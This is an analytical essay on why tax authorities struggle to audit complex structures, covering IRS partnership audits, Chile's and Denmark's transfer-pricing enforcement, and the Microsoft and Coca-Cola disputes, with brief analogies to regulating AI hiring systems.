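The high no-change rate could mean that the IRS mostly audited honest partnerships, or that its examiners couldn't find what was wrong. GAO considered both explanations and couldn't choose between them. Comments from IRS auditors in GAO's 2014 focus groups gave some support to the second explanation. The auditors said they sometimes didn't know which tier to start with, and one thought the only way to find duplicated deductions was to audit every tier.

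IRS auditors rarely had time to spare when examining large partnerships. The IRS generally has three years after a return is filed to finish an audit. For tax years 2007 to 2018, the average audit of a large partnership ended 1,090 days after filing, five days short of three years. The audit took 614 days on average, so about 16 months had passed before it began.

Examiners recorded an average of 345 hours per audit, or about four hours a week. So for most of an audit's duration, they were waiting or working on other cases. In the 2014 focus groups, auditors said they waited weeks or months for help from specialists and sometimes ran out of time and closed an audit with no change to the return. The IRS doesn't record how often this happens, but fewer than 1% of the audits in GAO's later data had an extension.

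A time limit can therefore protect a complex structure even if an examiner could eventually understand it. If tracing each tier took a month, an examiner with 18 months would have eight left after tracing a ten-tier partnership, but would run out of time before finishing a 20-tier one. Owners may also be able to use up time on purpose, and some auditors suspected that partnerships were deliberately vague about who represented them. An AI authority could face a similar deadline in practice, because companies may replace their models or delete their logs before an examiner gets to them.

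### The letters that led to no audits

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) oversees the IRS. Its March 2026 report, *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy*, covers all partnerships with at least $10 million in assets, a much larger group than GAO's. The audit rate for these partnerships fell from 2.7% for tax year 2011 to less than 0.1% for 2023, while the number of returns rose from 140,577 to 334,686. That implies about 3,800 audits for 2011 and fewer than 335 for 2023. The 2023 figure may rise a little, since the time limit for those returns generally expires in 2027.

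In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheet totals at the end of one year did not match those at the start of the next. Partnerships have to explain any such difference. The IRS accepted the replies of 138 partnerships and rejected those of 182, and the other 163 never answered. A missing or inadequate reply was supposed to make an audit possible, but in April 2024 IRS officials decided not to audit any of the 483.

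By then the IRS was short of time as well as staff. The letters concerned returns for 2021, which partnerships had filed in 2022, so the three-year limit for auditing them would end in 2025. The IRS usually doesn't start an audit with less than 12 months left. It had planned for two agents to review each reply at the same time, but it lacked the staff, so the second agent started only after the first had finished.

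Complexity explains little of this failure, because the IRS had already found the discrepancies. Similarly, New York's audit reports for hiring software had faults that anyone could see by reading them. Officials dropped the cases of 345 partnerships with unexplained discrepancies, partly to free staff for a programme that audits the very largest partnerships, whose cases were probably more complex.

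That programme has found little so far. The IRS chose 82 returns for 2021 and had closed 36 of the cases by the end of 2025, 33 of them with no change. This 92% no-change rate may be misleadingly high, because an audit that finds nothing can end sooner than one that finds a problem. If every remaining case led to a change, the overall rate would be 40%. Still, the early results give no sign that choosing the largest partnerships was enough to find violations.

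The IRS had hoped to raise the audit rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets to 1% for tax year 2026, using money Congress granted in 2022. Congress has since taken back $41.8 billion of the $45.6 billion meant for enforcement. The IRS unit for partnerships and similar businesses also lost more than 20% of its 1,079 employees during 2025. Nearly half of those who left were revenue agents, who do the audits.

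The cuts affected simple cases too. Officials responsible for small businesses and self-employed people paused new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year, according to a second TIGTA report in August, covered by the tax news site Taxgirl (2026). Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that new audits fell by 30% for individuals and by 27% for those with incomes above $400,000. Audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal 2025 (NPR, *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*, 2026), or by $3.5 billion (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*).

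### Measuring the complexity of 7.4 million partnerships

GAO and TIGTA sort partnerships mainly by size. *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures* (Hess, Black and colleagues, 2025) measures complexity directly, using confidential IRS records for 2013 to 2015. The sample has 7.4 million firm-years, with each partnership counted once for each year it appears.

The researchers traced each partnership's ownership through any owner that passed its income along, stopping at people and ordinary corporations, which pay their own tax. They called a partnership simple if it stood alone and only individuals owned it, and complex otherwise. Simple partnerships made up 80% of the sample.

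They also gave each partnership a complexity score from ten features of its structure. These include the number of partnerships, corporations, trusts and individuals, the longest chain between a partnership and a taxpayer, and whether ownership runs in a circle. The score is a weighted sum:

complexity = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the partnership is above or below average on one feature, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The researchers set the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation across the ten features. The longest chain has the largest weight, 0.44, and circular ownership the smallest, 0.09. The score captures only 28% of the variation, so two partnerships with the same score can have quite different structures.

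The IRS had audited 16,699 of the firm-years, and about half of those audits led to an assessment, a bill for more tax. Hess and colleagues compared the audits, adjusting for assets, types of income, industry and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity made an assessment about two percentage points less likely, a relative drop of 4%. For the most complex partnerships in the sample, the drop was about 7.7 percentage points.

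The same increase in complexity made an audit slightly more likely to find nothing, but it raised the average amount assessed per audit by about $13,200, counting the audits that found nothing. Among audits that led to an assessment, it raised the average by about $56,700, although the statistical evidence for that figure is weaker.

Complexity doesn't seem to have kept the IRS from selecting these partnerships for audit, either. The paper's counts imply that the IRS audited 0.25% of complex partnerships and 0.22% of simple ones. Complex partnerships had almost three times the assets on average, so size may have hidden some effect of complexity, as in the introduction's example of large and small companies. Still, the difference in audit rates is much smaller than the worry about complex systems would suggest.

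The results are less relevant to very complex structures for two reasons. The researchers left out 2.2 million firm-years in webs with more than a million people and entities because they couldn't untangle those webs. Many of the partnerships they called complex were also only slightly so. About 63% of the complex structures contained a single partnership, which counted as complex because, for example, a trust or a corporation was among its owners.

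### Why complex audits found violations less often

Hess and colleagues tested three explanations for the lower chance of an assessment. One was that the IRS selected complex partnerships for audit differently. They concluded that this was unlikely because the audited partnerships had about the same spread of complexity scores as the whole sample.

This test is fairly weak. Suppose the IRS audits 1% of simple partnerships and 1% of complex ones, but its warning signs work well only on simple returns. The audited group would have the same mix of complexity as the population, but its simple partnerships would include a larger share of violators than simple partnerships overall. The researchers couldn't publish an analysis of how the IRS selects cases, because it might have helped taxpayers avoid audits.

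The results did not support another possible explanation, that the owners of complex partnerships had better tax advice. The researchers expected better advice to make complexity matter most where the owners were rich or the tax preparer was sophisticated, but they found no such pattern. The effect of complexity was close to zero among partnerships with at least one partner earning over $1 million, and about three percentage points among the others.

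That counts against expert planning as the whole explanation, but the paper's numbers are consistent with it being part of the explanation. Audits led to an assessment in 42% of the cases with a high-earning partner and 53% of the rest. High-earning partners may therefore have done better regardless of the partnership's structure, either because they hid income well or because they followed the law. The test of sophisticated preparers is inconclusive because it includes only 263 audits, and its margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way, several times the effect the researchers were looking for.

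They favoured the explanation that examiners handle complex cases differently. The distribution of time spent on simple audits had one peak, whereas the distribution for complex audits had two, at about four and 33 hours. Many of the four-hour audits ended with no change. Complex audits were also more likely to last over 200 hours, and these long audits more often produced large assessments.

The pattern fits this explanation, but Hess and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove a cause. Closing a case after four hours may be sensible if the examiner has seen that nothing is wrong, since it frees time for better cases. But the examiner may also have given up after a brief look at the structure. These cases look the same in the records because nobody went back to examine the closed cases more thoroughly.

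### What an extra audit would bring in

The IRS assessed about $20 in tax for every $1 it spent auditing complex partnerships, compared with $10 for simple ones. Hess and colleagues calculated each figure by dividing total tax assessed by the total cost of examiners' time and overheads. On these figures, a tax authority that wants revenue has a strong reason to audit complex partnerships.

The researchers also describe the $20 as eight times the return on corporate audits, but this comparison is less reliable. The $2.50 corporate figure comes from an earlier study, which estimated that cutting $13.7 billion from enforcement cost the IRS $34.3 billion in collections. The $20 counts proposed assessments, some of which the IRS may never collect. TIGTA's March report repeats the eightfold figure but wrongly applies it to the size of the average adjustment.

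The average return on past audits can also differ from the return on the next one. Suppose the IRS spends $10,000 on each of ten audits and finds that two of the partnerships owe $1 million each while the other eight owe nothing. It has assessed $20 for every $1 spent. If it chose those two because their tax returns looked the most suspicious, an eleventh audit might well find nothing. If it chose all ten almost at random, an eleventh would bring in about $200,000 on average. GAO's criticism of how the IRS selects partnerships makes the second case more plausible than it would otherwise be, but we can't tell from either figure how much a large expansion of audits would raise.

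The $20 figure does not contradict GAO's finding that when an audit changed a large partnership's return, the average adjustment was minus $264,000, because the two results measure different things in very different groups.

| | GAO | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships | At least $100 million in assets and 100 partners | Nearly all, except those in the largest webs |
| Average assets | $818 million (2019) | $1.5 million among audited partnerships |
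| Tax years | 2010 to 2018 | 2013 to 2015 |
| Measure | Change in the partnership's income, on changed returns only | Tax assessed per dollar of audit cost |
| Result | Minus $264,000 | $20 for complex partnerships, $10 for simple ones |

An audit can lower a partnership's income and still raise its partners' tax. Suppose an audit cuts the partnership's income by $100,000 but reclassifies $1 million of the rest from long-term gain, taxed at 20%, to ordinary income, taxed at 37%. The reclassification adds $170,000 to the partners' tax, while the cut in income reduces it by at most $37,000.

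GAO's average also depends on very few audits, so one big case can change it a lot. GAO reported in 2014 that the average adjustment per audit was plus $9.3 million in fiscal 2011 and minus $3.9 million in fiscal 2013. Neither set of figures shows whether audits of the largest webs pay for themselves, because Hess and colleagues left those webs out and GAO didn't calculate the tax that the partners finally paid.

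### Making the partnership answer for its partners

Until 2018, a 1982 law required the IRS to divide any audit adjustment among the partnership's taxable owners and bill each of them. Staff did much of this by hand from paper returns. In a partnership with thousands of owners, each share could be too small to be worth collecting. IRS officials told GAO that they closed an estimated 65% to 70% of partners' returns without passing on any adjustment.

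The IRS also needed a particular partner to represent the partnership, but the law didn't require the partnership to name one on its return. The representative could be another entity, in which case auditors had to track down a person who could act for it. Auditors said this could take months out of the roughly 18 they had.

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 changed both rules for tax years starting in 2018 or later. The IRS can now generally assess the tax on the partnership itself, and it deals with one representative who has sole authority to act for the partnership. Partnerships with 100 or fewer partners can opt out, unless any partner is itself a partnership, a trust or one of certain other entities.

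Partnerships can still choose to pass an adjustment on to their partners, which TIGTA describes as pushing it out. But the partnership now has to calculate each partner's share, which the IRS used to do.

IRS officials told GAO that the new procedure had reduced their administrative work. It is less clear that audits have become faster or more successful. By March 2023, the IRS had closed only 28 of its 58 audits of large partnerships for 2018, and GAO had too little data to measure any effect on how long audits took. Among partnerships of all sizes, the share of audits that ended with no change to the return was 44% for 2014 and 47% for 2021. Staffing and case selection also changed in those years, so the law may have helped even though this share didn't fall.

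The law probably has not done much to lower the no-change rate, because it mainly helps once an examiner has found something, and the examiner still has to trace the income. A rule that made one company answer for the whole hiring pipeline would probably have a similar effect. The authority would know whom to question and fine, but would still have to establish that the shortlist was unfair.

### Ordinary reasons for complicated ownership

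Many complex partnerships exist for reasons unrelated to tax evasion. A property company may put each building in a separate partnership so that a lawsuit over one doesn't threaten the others. Partnerships also let owners divide profits flexibly and legally avoid the separate tax on corporate income. An investment fund that buys into another fund also adds a tier to the structure.

A partnership can become more complex because of someone else's decision. An IRS official told GAO that the number of partnerships with over a million partners rose from 17 in 2011 to 1,809 in 2012, mostly because a few investment funds had bought more stakes in other partnerships. Similarly, a company's interviewing agent can become part of a pipeline because a customer connects it to two other products.

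Rebecca Lester, one of the researchers behind the spiderweb study, is more suspicious. In *Mapping the maze where the IRS could find billions in unpaid taxes*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, she said it was very hard to imagine that such webs existed for purely legal purposes. She pointed to the larger assessments as a sign that complexity is associated with more tax avoidance. The assessments are reasonable evidence about the partnerships that received them, but about half of all the audits led to none. They also don't show that the owners chose a complicated structure to make an audit harder.

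In a 2022 review, the IRS suggested that tax advisers may think enforcement is weaker for partnerships, and that this belief may have encouraged people to use partnerships to break the rules. GAO's figures give advisers good reason to think so, but the review didn't measure how many people had acted on the belief.

The IRS can win complicated cases when it pursues them. In February 2026, the US Tax Court upheld the agency's denial of more than $713 million in deductions that followed the restructuring of a partnership, Otay Project. But the court imposed no penalties, because the taxpayers had relied in good faith on opinions from three firms, according to Holland & Knight's *No $713 Million Deduction in Partnership Basis-Shifting Transaction*. A partnership that collects similar opinions before it files may risk little beyond the tax it owed, interest and legal fees.

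## Multinational companies: Chile's reform and Europe's choice of cases

American partnerships escape partly because the IRS audits few of them. Chile and Denmark examined multinational companies more closely, using specialist teams to check what each part of a company charges the others. In Chile, researchers found no clear increase in the tax that multinationals paid. The Danish team raised a lot of money, but mostly at the expense of countries that tax companies about as heavily as Denmark does.

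### How a price moves profit

A transfer price is the price one part of a company charges another part. It helps determine which country can tax the profit. Suppose a subsidiary earns €10 million in a country with a 25% tax rate, before paying its parent for the use of a brand. The parent is in a country with a 5% rate. If the brand fee is €2 million, the subsidiary owes €2 million in tax and the parent owes €100,000. If the fee is €8 million, the subsidiary owes €500,000 and the parent owes €400,000. The higher fee cuts the group's tax bill from €2.1 million to €900,000, even though the business is the same.

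To limit this, most countries require companies to use the arm's-length price, which is what two unrelated companies would have agreed on. This works reasonably well for coffee beans, which unrelated companies trade every day, but badly for a brand that the parent has never licensed to anyone else. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that writes the standard guidelines, accepts several ways of estimating the price, and the results can differ widely. If the parent spends €1 million a year on the brand, adding a 10% profit margin gives a fee of €1.1 million. If an examiner instead credits the brand with half of the subsidiary's €10 million, the fee is €5 million. The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement poses a similar problem for agents.

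Companies can also distort the comparison by changing the prices they charge outsiders to make their internal prices look normal. Cristea and Nguyen (2016) had to correct for this in *Transfer Pricing by Multinational Firms*, which found that Danish multinationals lowered their export prices to low-tax countries between 1999 and 2006.

### Chile's reform and the tax it raised

About 5,500 of Chile's 300,000 companies are multinationals, and they pay over 60% of its corporate income tax. In 2011 the tax authority set up a specialist unit for transfer prices. A 2012 law then required multinationals to report all their transactions with foreign affiliates and explain how they had set the prices. It also shifted the burden of proof over those prices from the authority to the companies. International Tax Review's *Chilean tax authority increases transfer pricing audits* dates the law to 27 September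 2012. The authority doubled the number of its transfer-pricing experts, and audits rose from seven in 2010 to an average of 54 a year in 2012–2015.

In *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (2022, revised January 2026), Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues used tax and customs records to measure what changed. They first compared each multinational's payments to its affiliates with its payments to unrelated companies in the same foreign country. Where the foreign tax rate was one percentage point lower, payments to affiliates were about 5% higher relative to payments to unrelated companies. Payments to unrelated companies showed no such pattern, which suggests that tax was the reason.

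If the reform had worked, payments to affiliates should have become less sensitive to foreign tax rates. Instead, the estimated sensitivity rose from 4.9% to 6.2% per percentage point, though the increase could be chance. At the low end of the margin of error, it would have fallen only to 4.2%. Imports that probably came from affiliates showed no decline in sensitivity either.

They then compared the tax paid by 2,752 multinationals with that paid by 11,325 Chilean companies that traded or made payments abroad but had no known foreign affiliates. The multinationals were much larger, so the researchers divided each company's tax by its payroll and adjusted for its industry, sales and assets before the reform. The estimated effect on the multinationals' tax was between −0.2% and +0.6%, depending on the number of years included.

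That estimate is about zero, with a margin of error of roughly 10% either way. By the study's own comparison, Chile was losing the equivalent of 20% of multinationals' corporate tax to profit shifting. The reform could therefore have cut the loss by about half, or increased it by about half, without the study detecting the change. The result for payments abroad is more precise, and I think it is better evidence that the reform did little.

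Of the 211 multinationals in the study that the authority audited, 33 (16%) paid more tax as a result. They paid an extra $68.1 million from 2011 to 2015, or about $13.6 million a year, which is around 1% of what the multinationals in the study paid in corporate tax anyway. In 2010, the authority had collected $17.2 million from only seven audits. Audit revenue clearly didn't grow in line with the roughly eightfold increase in audits, but one or two big cases could explain the 2010 total, so the figures don't show that the extra audits reduced revenue.

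### More paperwork and more advice

The reform had a much more obvious effect on the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The firms told the researchers they had eight transfer-pricing consultants in Chile before the reform and 95 a few years after. Online career profiles show a smaller increase, from nine to 67. The number of other tax consultants at the same firms grew by less than 50% between 2010 and 2015, so the increase wasn't just part of a general growth in tax consulting.

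To find out what the consultants were doing, Bustos and colleagues held 20 confidential interviews with consultants, companies' own tax staff and government auditors. Most companies first hired a consultant to help with the new forms. The consultant had to go through all the company's internal transactions, and often noticed ways to pay less tax. One consultant estimated that 60% of clients "graduate" from help with the forms to tax planning, and that another 25% come for planning from the start.

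A duty to document prices can reduce tax revenue. Suppose a consultant could save a company $50,000 a year in tax but would charge $80,000 for the work, so the company declines. A new law then requires a report that the company could prepare itself for $120,000. The consultant offers to write the report and plan the company's taxes for $140,000, since both jobs start with the same records. The company accepts because the tax planning now adds only $20,000 to the cost of the report and saves $50,000. The government gets the report but collects $50,000 less in tax.

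Stronger enforcement works in the other direction, because it makes planning riskier. In the researchers' model, a company's reported rate of profit in a country differs from its true rate by:

reported rate − true rate = (θ/F) × (average tax rate across the group − local tax rate)

Here θ is the accountants' skill at avoiding detection and F is the strength of enforcement. In a country with above-average taxes, the result is negative, so the company underreports its profit there. If the government doubles F and the company hires accountants who are twice as skilled, the underreporting stays the same.

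The model assumes that companies without outside consultants hardly shift profits. But Chile's multinationals were already doing so when the Big Four had only eight specialists in the country. They may have been getting advice abroad, or their own accountants may have been good at profit shifting. So the consultants could help explain why profit shifting survived the reform, but not how it started.

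The researchers also couldn't see which companies had hired consultants, so they couldn't check whether those companies later paid less tax. They did find signs of one strategy mentioned in the interviews, concentrating services such as marketing and human resources in fewer countries. The number of countries where multinationals paid affiliates fell by 36%, relative to the number where they paid unrelated companies. Tax planning is one explanation, but a company might also do this to run more efficiently or to have fewer transactions to document.

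Advice also grew after reforms elsewhere. Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato (2025), in *Do Transfer Pricing Reforms Lead to a Boom in Tax Consultants?*, compared transfer-pricing consultants with people in similar jobs in four countries that had tightened their rules. Relative to those jobs, the number of consultants more than doubled in Chile and rose by about 70% in Uruguay and 58% in Spain. It didn't clearly change in Colombia, which already had fairly strict rules and many consultants. The study didn't measure tax revenue, so it doesn't show whether the advice cancelled out the reforms in Spain and Uruguay too.

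### Other explanations for Chile's result

Chile raised its corporate tax rate from 17% to 20% in 2011, the year Bustos and colleagues treat as the start of the reform. This gave multinationals more reason to move profit abroad, which domestic companies can't do as easily, so profit shifting might have increased without the reform. The researchers got similar results for payments abroad when they used the difference between Chile's rate and the foreign rate. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for the tax that companies paid.

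The reform may also have made companies' internal prices more accurate without increasing the tax they paid. One consultant said companies began to charge for services within the group that they hadn't explicitly charged for before. Suppose a Chilean subsidiary had been paying $100,000 too much for a brand, while its parent handled its recruitment for free. If the reform leads the company to correct the brand fee and add a fair $100,000 charge for recruitment, its Chilean profit stays the same. The rules would have worked as intended, but a study of tax payments would find no effect.

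Companies filed the first new reports in 2013, so the early "reform" years include a period when they had nothing new to file. This timing problem matters less because the researchers also examined each year separately up to 2015 and found no later fall in profit shifting.

### Which cases Denmark chose

Chile's results concern how companies respond to enforcement, while Denmark's concern which cases the authority pursues. For *Externalities in International Tax Enforcement* (2020), Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman obtained confidential records of every transfer-price correction the Danish tax authority made in three years between 2008 and 2015. A correction raises the profit a company must report in Denmark.

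There were 185 corrections, averaging about €24 million each. By value, 82% moved profit to Denmark from other high-tax countries and only 18% from tax havens, even under a broad definition of a haven that includes Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The haven corrections came to €266 million a year, compared with an estimated €2.67 billion that companies shifted from Denmark to havens in 2015.

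In the cases the authority pursued, the affiliates' countries had tax rates 4.1 percentage points above Denmark's on average. If it had picked affiliates at random, the difference would have been 2.3 points. Danish companies have many affiliates in high-tax countries, but this could explain only part of the pattern.

If every correction had stood, Denmark would have gained €315 million a year in tax and other countries would have lost €333 million, so the companies would have paid slightly less tax overall.

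The evidence from other countries is thinner but similar. In a 2014 EY survey, tax authorities in 26 large economies most often named the United States, Germany and Japan as the focus of their transfer-pricing work. None put Ireland in its top three, although the researchers consider it the largest destination for shifted profits. About 11% of the formal disputes that high-tax EU members had started by 2011 involved an EU tax haven. That figure probably understates the attention havens get, since a company has little reason to ask for a refund from a country that barely taxed it. The journal version, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023), reaches the same main conclusion.

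### Why Sweden is an easier target than Bermuda

Denmark's corporate tax rate was 22% in 2015, and so was Sweden's. Bermuda's was zero. A euro of profit that the Danish authority moves to Denmark brings in 22 cents wherever it came from. The authority's expected gain from a case is:

expected gain = Danish tax rate × profit moved × chance that the correction stands

Suppose Denmark's tax authority can move €10 million of profit from Sweden with a 90% chance of success, or €15 million from Bermuda with a 50% chance. The Swedish case would bring in €1.98 million in tax on average and the Bermudan one €1.65 million, so an authority with time for only one should choose Sweden. But Sweden would then give up as much tax as Denmark gains, leaving the company's total tax unchanged, whereas winning the Bermudan case would increase it.

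The chances of success differ partly because the company has little reason to contest the Swedish case. It owes 22% tax either way, and EU countries have a procedure for settling such disputes within two years. If it loses the Bermudan case, it owes an extra €3.3 million, so it has good reason to hire lawyers. In Denmark, companies were 50% more likely to appeal a correction that involved a tax haven.

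Tørsløv and colleagues use this to work out how much profit a company can safely shift. In their model, ordinary companies make honest pricing mistakes of up to *b* in either direction, and the authority has enough staff to correct a share *n* of their prices. It starts with the largest mistakes in its favour. A company that wants to avoid tax keeps its case just unattractive enough for the authority to prefer the honest mistakes. If *n* is below one half, the amount it can shift is:

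safe amount = (s₁/s₂) × *b* × (1 − 2*n*)

Here s₁ is the share of a correction the authority can expect to keep in an ordinary case, and s₂ is the share in a haven case. If *b* is €10 million, *n* is 10%, s₁ is 0.9 and s₂ is 0.5, the company can safely shift €14.4 million. If the authority hires enough staff to raise *n* to 40%, the safe amount falls to €3.6 million. At 50% it falls to zero, because the authority then has time to correct every mistake worth correcting and to take on the haven case.

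The company can also make the case against it harder to win, through legal pressure or an opaque structure. If that halves s₂, the safe amount doubles to €28.8 million. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that companies choose complexity to avoid enforcement, which neither New York's record nor the partnership data could show. But the researchers didn't test this part of the model, because they didn't measure how opaque the Danish companies were.

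The Danish pattern also has possible explanations outside the model. Retired European Commission officials told the researchers that companies prepare more extensive documents for transactions with havens, which might leave less to correct. Havens' tax authorities may also refuse to supply information. Both would make haven cases take more work to win, so they still fit the general idea that authorities prefer cases that take less work.

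Knowing where the problem lies doesn't seem to be enough to change this. Some authorities told EY that they were looking at low-tax countries, yet the well-known havens almost never came up in their disputes. The Danish officials almost certainly knew that companies shift profits to places like Bermuda, though they may not have known how much they were losing, because the €2.67 billion estimate came out after they had chosen these cases.

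Denmark's authority examined large, complex multinationals but mostly pursued the transactions they had least reason to defend. An AI authority could similarly open a case on the hiring pipeline, find that one vendor had failed to register its agent, and accept a quick settlement without testing whether the shortlists were unfair. Its records would then show that it had examined a complex system and found a violation.

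### Whether specialist units pay for themselves

For Denmark alone, the specialist unit looks like a good investment. Its corrections added about 4% to the country's corporate tax base with only around 62 cases a year. Negotiations with other countries usually cut the Danish claim by about 30%, but even €220 million a year would pay for many examiners. A government that cares only about its own revenue has little reason to change how the unit picks its cases.

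Chile's unit is harder to judge. It collected enough to cover the salaries of a few dozen specialists, but the authority had collected more in 2010, before the unit existed. Interviewees disagreed about whether a bigger budget would help. One consultant thought there was "a ton of money to recover" with more audits, while another pointed out that audits are good business for the Big Four.

Good examiners are also hard to keep. Several people praised the experts Chile's authority had recruited from consulting firms abroad, but many of them later left for the private sector. According to one interviewee, a Big Four firm hired the person who wrote Chile's transfer-pricing regulation. Tørsløv and colleagues counted about 330,000 people worldwide who mention transfer pricing on their LinkedIn profiles, and roughly 1% of them worked for governments.

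Meanwhile, profit shifting has continued. Viertola (2024), in *Transfer (mis)pricing of multinational enterprises*, found that Finnish multinationals underpriced their exports to low-tax countries between 2013 and 2019. The International Growth Centre (2024) puts the worldwide loss at around 10% of corporate tax revenue and reports that profit shifting is still rising after two decades of efforts to stop it. It might have risen faster without those efforts. But the number of countries with transfer-pricing rules grew from 28 in the late 1990s to 177 by 2019, so a lack of rules can no longer be the main reason profit shifting continues.

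## Microsoft and Coca-Cola: two long tax disputes

Denmark's tax authority mostly left the hardest transfer-pricing cases alone. The IRS has pursued two such cases, against Microsoft and Coca-Cola, for more than a decade. Each is about how much profit an American company could leave with subsidiaries outside the reach of US corporate tax. The IRS has won in the Tax Court against Coca-Cola, which has appealed. The amount Microsoft owes seems never to have come before a judge.

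### Microsoft's deal in Puerto Rico

Daniel Goff, a senior Microsoft executive, wrote in October 2023 that the dispute was mainly about cost-sharing. In a cost-sharing arrangement, a parent company and a subsidiary split the cost of developing a product, and each gets the right to profit from it in its own part of the world. US rules allow this, but the parent usually has valuable technology already, so the subsidiary also has to make a "buy-in" payment for its share of that technology.

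Suppose a program will bring in $10 billion in the subsidiary's territory, and the subsidiary pays $2 billion towards developing it. The subsidiary keeps $7 billion of profit if the buy-in is $1 billion, but only $2 billion if the buy-in is $6 billion. At the 35% US tax rate of the time, that $5 billion difference is worth $1.75 billion in tax. Nobody sells the rights to Windows on an open market, so an examiner has to estimate a fair buy-in from forecasts.

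The IRS began auditing Microsoft's deals in the 2000s. According to a ProPublica account republished by Fortune (2023), an early audit ended in 2011 with a fairly modest change. Earlier that year, the IRS had set up a unit to examine deals that sent US profits to tax havens. The unit's leader thought the Puerto Rican arrangement deserved a much closer look, so the IRS withdrew its finding and started building a far more thorough case.

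The IRS also hired a private law firm, Quinn Emanuel. Microsoft requested records about the contract in September 2014 and later sued to get them. The IRS eventually handed them over and the two sides dropped the lawsuit, according to International Tax Review's *Microsoft IRS transfer pricing case dismissed*. This did not settle how much tax Microsoft owed. An authority that lacks expertise can hire outside experts, as the EU's AI Office can by appointing outside evaluators, but the company may then contest the hiring as well as the findings.

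In a separate lawsuit, the IRS sought documents from Microsoft. The judge ruled for the IRS in 2020, almost three years after the last motions and shortly after ProPublica asked the court for an update. He found that tax avoidance was "a significant purpose, if not the sole purpose" of the transactions (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The finding is damaging for Microsoft, but the ruling concerned access to the documents and did not determine what the rights were worth.

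In October 2023, Microsoft disclosed in a filing that the IRS wanted at least $28.9 billion for the tax years 2004 to 2013 (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft said it would appeal the proposed adjustments. Microsoft's Goff wrote that the company had always followed the IRS's rules and paid what it owed. The company also said taxes paid under a 2017 law would reduce the bill by about $10 billion. Analysts in Bloomberg Government's *IRS’s $28.9 Billion Tax Claim Against Microsoft, Explained* thought Microsoft could end up paying much less, as technology companies often had in earlier disputes.

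No public settlement or ruling on the amount seems to have come by late 2026, 22 years after the first tax year in dispute. The usual three-year limit on audits didn't end the case because a company can agree to extend it, and some court disputes over documents pause it. Large companies often agree because the IRS may otherwise bill them based on the evidence it has. Examiners of large partnerships, however, almost never got an extension.

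### The formula Coca-Cola and the IRS agreed on

Coca-Cola's foreign subsidiaries, which it calls supply points, make the concentrate for its drinks and sell it to bottlers. They pay the American parent to use its brands and recipes. In 1996, Coca-Cola and the IRS settled a dispute over those payments for 1987 to 1995 with a formula called 10-50-50. According to International Tax Review, each supply point kept a profit equal to 10% of its sales and split the remaining profit equally with the parent.

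Suppose a supply point sells $100 million of concentrate and makes $70 million before paying for the brand. It keeps $10 million plus half of the other $60 million, or $40 million in all, and the parent gets $30 million. More generally:

supply point's share of the profit = 50% + 5% × (sales ÷ total profit)

So as long as there was any profit left to split, the supply point kept more than half.

Coca-Cola kept using the formula after 1995, and the IRS accepted it in every audit up to the tax year 2006 but rejected it for 2007 to 2009. Wolters Kluwer's *Will Coca-Cola’s $9 Billion Transfer Pricing Tax Court Loss Be Overturned* explains that, in the IRS's view, the parent had charged too little for its brands and recipes, which left the supply points with too much profit.

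The IRS replaced the formula with the comparable profits method, which starts from what independent companies earn for similar work. It chose independent bottlers of Coca-Cola drinks, some of them large public companies. In simplified form, the calculation is:

supply point's profit = bottlers' rate of return × supply point's assets

If bottlers earn 15% a year on their assets and the supply point in the example has assets of $80 million, it keeps $12 million. The parent's income rises from $30 million to $58 million.

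This method is attractive because the examiner never has to value the Coca-Cola brand. Any profit the supply points didn't earn by making concentrate goes to the parent, which owns the brand. But the method is reliable only if the comparison is sound, so the IRS had to convince a court that supply points were much like bottlers.

### Why the IRS won in 2020

After a trial in 2018, Judge Albert Lauber of the Tax Court issued a 240-page opinion in November 2020 that mostly sided with the IRS. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *IRS Wins Big in The Coca-Cola Company & Subs. v. Commissioner*, he found that the supply points were essentially "wholly-owned contract manufacturers". A contract manufacturer makes a product to someone else's design for a fairly ordinary profit.

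Coca-Cola argued that the supply points owned valuable assets. They had also spent money on marketing, which might have given them a claim to part of the brand's value. If so, a bottler's rate of return could have been too low for them. But the parent legally owned most of the trademarks they used, according to an IRS filing in Tax Notes' *IRS Defends Comparable Profits Method in Coco-Cola Case* (2019). Who owned the brand therefore seems to have mattered more than how each supply point ran its business.

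The legal test also helped the IRS. The court asked whether the agency had abused its discretion by choosing this method, so the IRS didn't have to prove that its price was the only right one. Coca-Cola did win a significant point when the judge let it count dividends the supply points had already paid to the parent against the extra royalties they owed.

The Coca-Cola result suggests that a simple outside benchmark can be more effective in court than a full reconstruction of a company. The IRS spent many years building a detailed case against Microsoft and still has no ruling on the amount. Even a ruling on the value of a company's rights may not end the dispute. The Tax Court valued Facebook's rights in 2025, but Facebook's parent, Meta, complains in Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* that the IRS is now using another method to value the same rights for 2017 to 2019.

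These are only a few cases. Microsoft's dispute hasn't failed in court, and it involves far more money. The IRS may also have used a benchmark in its unpublished claim. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a court accepted a benchmark for a large and complicated company even though the company insisted that its subsidiaries were special.

### Whether the IRS could change its method

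Coca-Cola's strongest argument is that the IRS treated it unfairly. The company writes in its report for the quarter to 3 July 2026 that the IRS confirmed its use of the formula in five successive audit cycles, then rejected it retroactively and without warning. The IRS billed the company in September 2015 and a month later designated the case for litigation, which ruled out a settlement. In Bloomberg Tax's *Business Group, Firms Say IRS Acted Improperly in Coca-Cola Case* (2025), the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, accused the agency of trying to "pull the rug out" from under the company.

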